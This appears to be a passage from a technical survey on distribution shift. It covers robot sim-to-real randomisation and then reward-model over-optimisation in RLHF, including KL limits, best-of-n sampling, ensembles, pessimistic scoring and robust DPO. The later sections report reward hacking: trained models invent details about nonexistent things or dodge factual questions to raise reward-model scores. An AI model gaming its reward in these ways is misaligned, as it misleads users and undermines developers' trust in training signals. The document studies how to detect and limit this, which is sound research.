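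They recommend randomising only the properties that cause trouble. Randomising only the delay during training, up to 20 milliseconds, raised the longest delay the robot could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds. The robot's own delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need this protection, but a robot with slower electronics might.

A racing drone did need randomisation. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the properties of two drones, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, and trained controllers with every property either fixed at its measured value or varied around it by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained one controller on a very wide range meant to cover both drones. Each controller made three 12-second flights on each drone it was meant for. The table gives the average score, which mainly rewards progress along the course.

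| Range | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The controllers trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation but soon missed a gate in reality. On the larger drone, performance was 59 points lower with 0% randomisation than with 10%, but only 9 points lower with 30%. An engineer unsure how much to randomise for such a drone should therefore err towards more.

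Ferede and colleagues tried giving the shared controller its recent states or actions, and even the drone's true properties, but saw no clear improvement in simulation. Controllers trained for one drone did better than the shared one, so this information should have been useful. The training method probably failed to use it.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) had more success with a different method in *RAPTOR*. They trained a separate controller for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained a single small network with memory to imitate all the controllers. The network flew 10 real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adapted to each within milliseconds.

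Two other studies found that an intermediate width worked best. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025), a humanoid robot's error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium and 0.27 with wide. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real robot had to pick up a banana placed within a 10-centimetre window. The best controller succeeded in 30% of trials after training on a window of the same size, 50% with a 20-centimetre window and 40% with a 30-centimetre one. Each percentage comes from 10 trials, and the wider windows came with more training examples, so the best width is uncertain.

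### Measuring the robot before choosing a range

Engineers can also use time on the real robot to measure its properties, which reduces the need to train on a wide range of simulated properties. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) studied this choice using a simulated pendulum in place of the real robot. The pendulum's true mass was 2.0 and its true length was 1.5, but the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

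| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the initial guess, with no measurements | −771 |
| Over a wide range that includes the true values, with no measurements | −749 |
| At the values estimated from 10 measurement runs | −344 |

Including the true values in the range helped very little, because the controller had to cope with too many other pendulums. Once the engineer had some measurements, letting the properties vary by 50% around the estimates worsened the score by 165 to 198 points. In a version with a poorer initial guess, some randomisation did help when the engineer had no measurements.

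Rizvi and Tomar caution that their simulator had the right equations and only two unknown properties, mass and length. Measuring these can't correct for something the simulator leaves out, such as a loose gear. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the important properties first and then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that a controller can learn the wrong behaviour from implausible combinations of properties.

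Real data can also show that a range is too narrow. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the researchers recorded 10 runs of a four-legged robot under a safe existing controller and compared the future rewards that several networks predicted for those runs. When training had varied the body's mass by up to 1 kilogram either way, the predictions differed too much, so the method blocked the new controller and widened the range. The final range was still narrower than the simulator's default of 5 kilograms either way, and the robot walked on three kinds of floor without a failure. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses real data to adapt the controller itself instead of relying on a fixed range.

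### What real trials add

A simulated test includes only the differences someone has programmed into it, so it can rank controllers in the wrong order, as it did for the drones. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), controllers trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well in simulation, so those results couldn't be used to decide how wide the randomisation should be. Simulation can also exaggerate how robust a controller is. One of Xie and colleagues' controllers could carry about 20 extra kilograms in simulation but only 8 on the real robot.

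The real robot can change too. OpenAI's earlier block-turning controller had averaged 18.8 successes, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again on their modified hand. Researchers should therefore test a new controller alongside an old one on the same hardware at the same time, rather than compare it with the old one's published score. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a comparison in which the evaluator didn't know which controller was running and tested each one 20 times from matching starting positions.

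Even 20 trials are often too few. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points after 10 trials and about 10 points after 100. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 trials per controller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a Toyota Research Institute team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

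Ten trials are enough to show that a controller trained without randomisation fails completely, but rarely enough to choose between two moderate randomisation widths. Repeating trials with the same controller also can't show how much its performance depended on luck in training. Ferede and colleagues flew each controller trained with randomisation three times on a given drone and got nearly identical scores, but they tested only one trained network per width. A second training run could easily reverse the one-point difference between the 10% and 20% widths on the larger drone.

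## Language models trained against a learned reward

A company that trains a chatbot can't pay people to read every answer the model produces during training. Instead, it asks them to compare a limited number of answers, and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. It then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

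For the reward model, the source distribution is the answers people compared, and the target distribution is the answers the language model gives after training. The training causes the shift, because each step towards higher scores also moves the language model's answers away from the ones that people compared. In the earlier cases the shift came from outside, since the bank did not change who applied for loans and the robot did not change how slippery the floor was.

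*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were usually better among the answers people compared, the reward model learns to favour length. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, even past the point where extra length helps. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, begins when true quality starts to fall while the reward model's score is still rising.

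The developer decides how far training can shift the model's answers. Stopping too soon is over-conservative and misses real improvements. A developer is over-aggressive if they keep training too long and trust reward scores that no longer reflect quality.

### The KL limit as a measure of trust

Training usually maximises

average score − λ · KL(new model, starting model)

The best new model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the same kind of tilt as in the worst-case calculation for voting policies, but towards high rewards instead of low ones. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.2. With a small λ, the new model therefore relies on the reward model's scores even for answers that the starting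 model almost never gave.

Some developers set a limit K on the KL divergence instead. Suppose the reward model's errors on the starting model's answers average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. By the formula for normal rewards in the voting case, no model within the limit can have an average error above

s · √(2K)

If s is 0.5 and K is 2, the scores overstate true quality by at most 1 point on average. A developer who believes that s is only 0.25 can allow a K of 8 with the same 1-point limit. Any choice of K therefore assumes a level of accuracy for the reward model. The reward model probably makes larger errors on unusual answers than a normal distribution implies, because it had few such answers to learn from, in which case the calculation is too optimistic.

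The KL divergence measures the language model's distance from the starting model, not from the answers people compared. Those answers often come from a different model, and then staying close to the starting model does not ensure that the reward model scores the language model's answers accurately.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by letting a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and the large one then supplied the true reward. One of their two ways of optimising was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence is

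log n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 samples give about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed

d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the best distance is d = 5, where the true reward is 2.5. Stopping at half that distance still gives 1.9, but going twice as far gives 0 and three times as far gives −7.5. (These values are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples.) Missing the best distance by one unit lowers the true reward by 0.1 in either direction. But a developer unsure of the reward model's accuracy may well be wrong by a factor of two, and then going too far loses four times as much reward as stopping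 too soon. Stopping early also can't leave the model worse than it started, whereas the formula sets no limit on the harm from continuing.

The difference between stopping too early and going too far is smaller for reinforcement learning, the other method tested, where the formula is d · (α − β · log d). Whatever the values of α and β, stopping at half the best distance gives 85% of the maximum gain, and going to twice the best distance gives 61%. For best-of-n sampling, the figures are 75% and 0%.

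In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be badly wrong for the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods still over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits their results well.

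### Setting the limit from the number of comparisons

More comparisons make a reward model more trustworthy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

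σ · √(2 · the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The part with K comes from the calculation used above for the reward model's errors. The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many random draws is at most about σ · √(2 · log(2pM)) above average. The learner knows nothing about the remaining answers, so it can expect only average quality from them.

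The limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit leaves some of the information in people's judgements unused, and a larger one allows more optimisation than those judgements can guide. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons justifies raising the limit by only about 6 nats.

The proof also suggests why real reward models do harm. The ideal reward model in the proof gives an average score to any answer that nobody has compared, so optimising against it never lowers the expected true reward. A trained network extrapolates instead and may give such an answer a very high score.

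In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced human judges, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted nearly as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The experiments did not train the language model itself.

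### Scoring answers pessimistically

A KL limit discourages every unusual answer, including good ones. A more selective approach lowers the score only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. One sign of a likely error is disagreement among several reward models trained on the same data.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 1.2, and give another answer scores of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, 1.5. But its lowest score is 0.5 and its average minus half the variance is 0.7, both below 1.2, so the two pessimistic rules choose the first answer.

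Taking the lowest of the five models' scores for each answer is more cautious than ordinary worst-case training, which would use the single model with the lowest average score over all answers. Here, the lowest score can come from a different model for each answer.

Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, both pessimistic rules prevented over-optimisation, but the plain average did not. Combining the models improved the final true reward over a single reward model by up to about 75% with the reversed labels and about 30% with clean ones.

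In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this took a penalty of 0.2, which gave up a significant part of the possible gain. The pessimistic scores therefore removed most of the need for a general limit on how far the model could move.

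An ensemble only helps if its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for the initial training on general text with five for the later training on preferences. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out source data. Yet two models with different initial training seeds chose different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time, and their disagreement grew as the language model trained against one of them.

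Ensembles of reward models that differed in their initial training did better than those that differed only in the later stage, and both did better than single models. But every member shared some errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. If all five reward models in an ensemble overrate long answers, their lowest score is also too high, and their variance may be close to zero, which would indicate little uncertainty about scores that are wrong.

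Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the lowest score generally worked less well than the average, the median or a penalised average. It had worked well for Coste and colleagues, but their preference labels came from a larger reward model instead of people, which may have made the errors easier to detect.

### When drawing more samples does harm

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how many samples best-of-n sampling should draw. Their answer depends on coverage, meaning how often the starting model already gives good answers:

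C = average, over answers from an ideal model, of (its probability / the starting model's probability)

C is the second moment of the importance weights, defined as in the bank's case but with the ideal model as the target. If the ideal model chooses evenly among the best tenth of the starting model's answers, C is 10.

Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the starting model's answers. (Precisely, ε² is the average squared error.) Best-of-n sampling can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, so it can raise the average squared error to at most n · ε². Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the true reward falls short of the ideal model's by at most

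C/n + ε · √n

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, and the second is the risk of choosing a bad one with an inflated score. The table shows the bound for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| Samples | Risk of missing good answers | Risk from reward errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 160 (best) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Drawing a tenth of the best number of samples gives a larger loss here than drawing ten times the best number. This is consistent with the fit of Gao and colleagues, because ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 to the KL divergence, much less than doubling d would. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss actually grows with √n. They also prove that, in general, even the best n can't match the best possible guarantee, which is about ε · √C, or 0.03 in this example.

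The pessimistic method reaches that guarantee by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one. Above some threshold, an answer's weight then rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The chi-squared penalty suits this problem because a model's average reward error is at most ε times the square root of its own coverage figure, which the chi-squared divergence limits directly. A model with a small KL divergence can still have a large coverage figure, because it can give a few answers enormous weights.

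For a penalty of strength b, the bound is

ε · √C + b · C + ε²/b

In the example, the best b is about 0.003 and gives a bound of 0.09. The bound rises to 0.35 whether b is ten times too large or ten times too small. With b fixed, drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee. But the best b depends on C and ε, which the developer usually does not know.

The practical gains depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues used the small language model Phi-3-Mini to generate 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n sampling reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured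 the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned b but fixed the number of samples at a high value.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, even when the reward model is right about them. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the network reproduces an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so their method lowers its score. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics as they varied the size of this penalty.

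| Weight on caution | Best accuracy at any number of samples | Accuracy with 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (caution only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

With 512 samples, too much caution lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while no caution lowered it by almost 10. BigBench-Hard contains difficult problems, mostly unlike those the small network was trained on. Accuracy there was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination and 22.1% with caution alone. The reward model was so unreliable on these problems that ignoring it worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, because caution favours answers that state the result in the required form.

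### When people's preferences differ from the training data

Shifts from outside also affect language models. The people who use a chatbot may have different preferences from those who compared its answers, or may ask about different subjects. Even a perfect model of the original judges would not solve this.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to DPO. Its KL version weights each training pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ assumes a larger shift. If one pair's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, it gets 1.1 times the other's weight at τ = 0.1 and 7.4 times at τ = 0.005. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the training pair changes slightly, multiplied by a coefficient that acts as the radius.

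In one experiment, researchers trained the small model GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually changed the test preferences to favour anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences stayed close to those in training, so robustness did reduce performance when the shift was small. As the preferences moved towards anger, ordinary DPO got much worse and the robust versions stayed roughly level.

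The researchers also trained larger models on preferences from a single reward model and gave them standard tests. The table shows three of the six scores for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning about stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| KL version, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| KL version, τ = 0.005 (larger assumed shift) | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

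Assuming a larger shift improved the mathematics score slightly but lowered the other two scores. These tests measure general skills, not agreement with people who have new preferences, so the gains over ordinary DPO may reflect less overfitting. The robust methods may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove guarantees in which halving the error in the model's parameters takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. It is not known whether a better guarantee is possible.

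Other versions restrict what may shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards only against changes in the preferences, on the grounds that more data will resolve uncertainty about which prompts and answers occur but not about what people want. *TPO* (2026) allows for both kinds of shift and for separate groups of people. Its guard against changed preferences also keeps the model from widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers without limit, which tends to happen in ordinary DPO.

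If the developer knows which group each judge belongs to, group DRO can be applied directly. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Ramesh and others that minimises the preference loss of the worst-served group. Chakraborty and others instead infer the groups from the data, learn a reward model for each, and maximise the lowest reward among the groups.

How much overall satisfaction falls when training protects the worst-served group depends on which answers are available. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied only by brief answers and 10% only by detailed ones. A model trained the ordinary way always answers briefly, which satisfies the 90% and none of the rest. A model trained to protect the worst-served group gives each kind of answer half the time, which satisfies only 50% of each group. If a brief answer followed by optional detail would satisfy 80% of each group, the second model would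 give that answer instead, and overall satisfaction would be only 10 points lower than with ordinary training.

### Over-optimisation in newer models

The central finding of Gao and colleagues still holds. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families against reward models of matched accuracy, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in true reward. True reward levelled off in these experiments, whereas Yu and colleagues saw accuracy fall as they drew more samples. Over-optimisation does not always follow the original curve, so the 2022 values of α and β can't be used to set a limit for a new model. Much of the public evidence also comes from fairly small models, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgements.

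Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on source data can behave very differently once language models are optimised against them. Wang and colleagues used two reward models that could not check facts. One rewarded confident details, and in at least 97% of tests the language models trained against it invented details about things that do not exist. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and the language models trained against it avoided answering between 67% and 98% of factual questions.

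Developers can reduce the shift by collecting new judgements during training, which moves the source distribution towards the model's current answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times, at equally spaced distances, adds β · d · log k to the final true reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller and smaller gains.

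Wang and colleagues tested audits that penalise the language model when an answer's score exceeds its true quality. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Auditing randomly chosen answers was as effective, per audit, as targeting specific ones, so a developer can use audits without knowing where the reward model fails.
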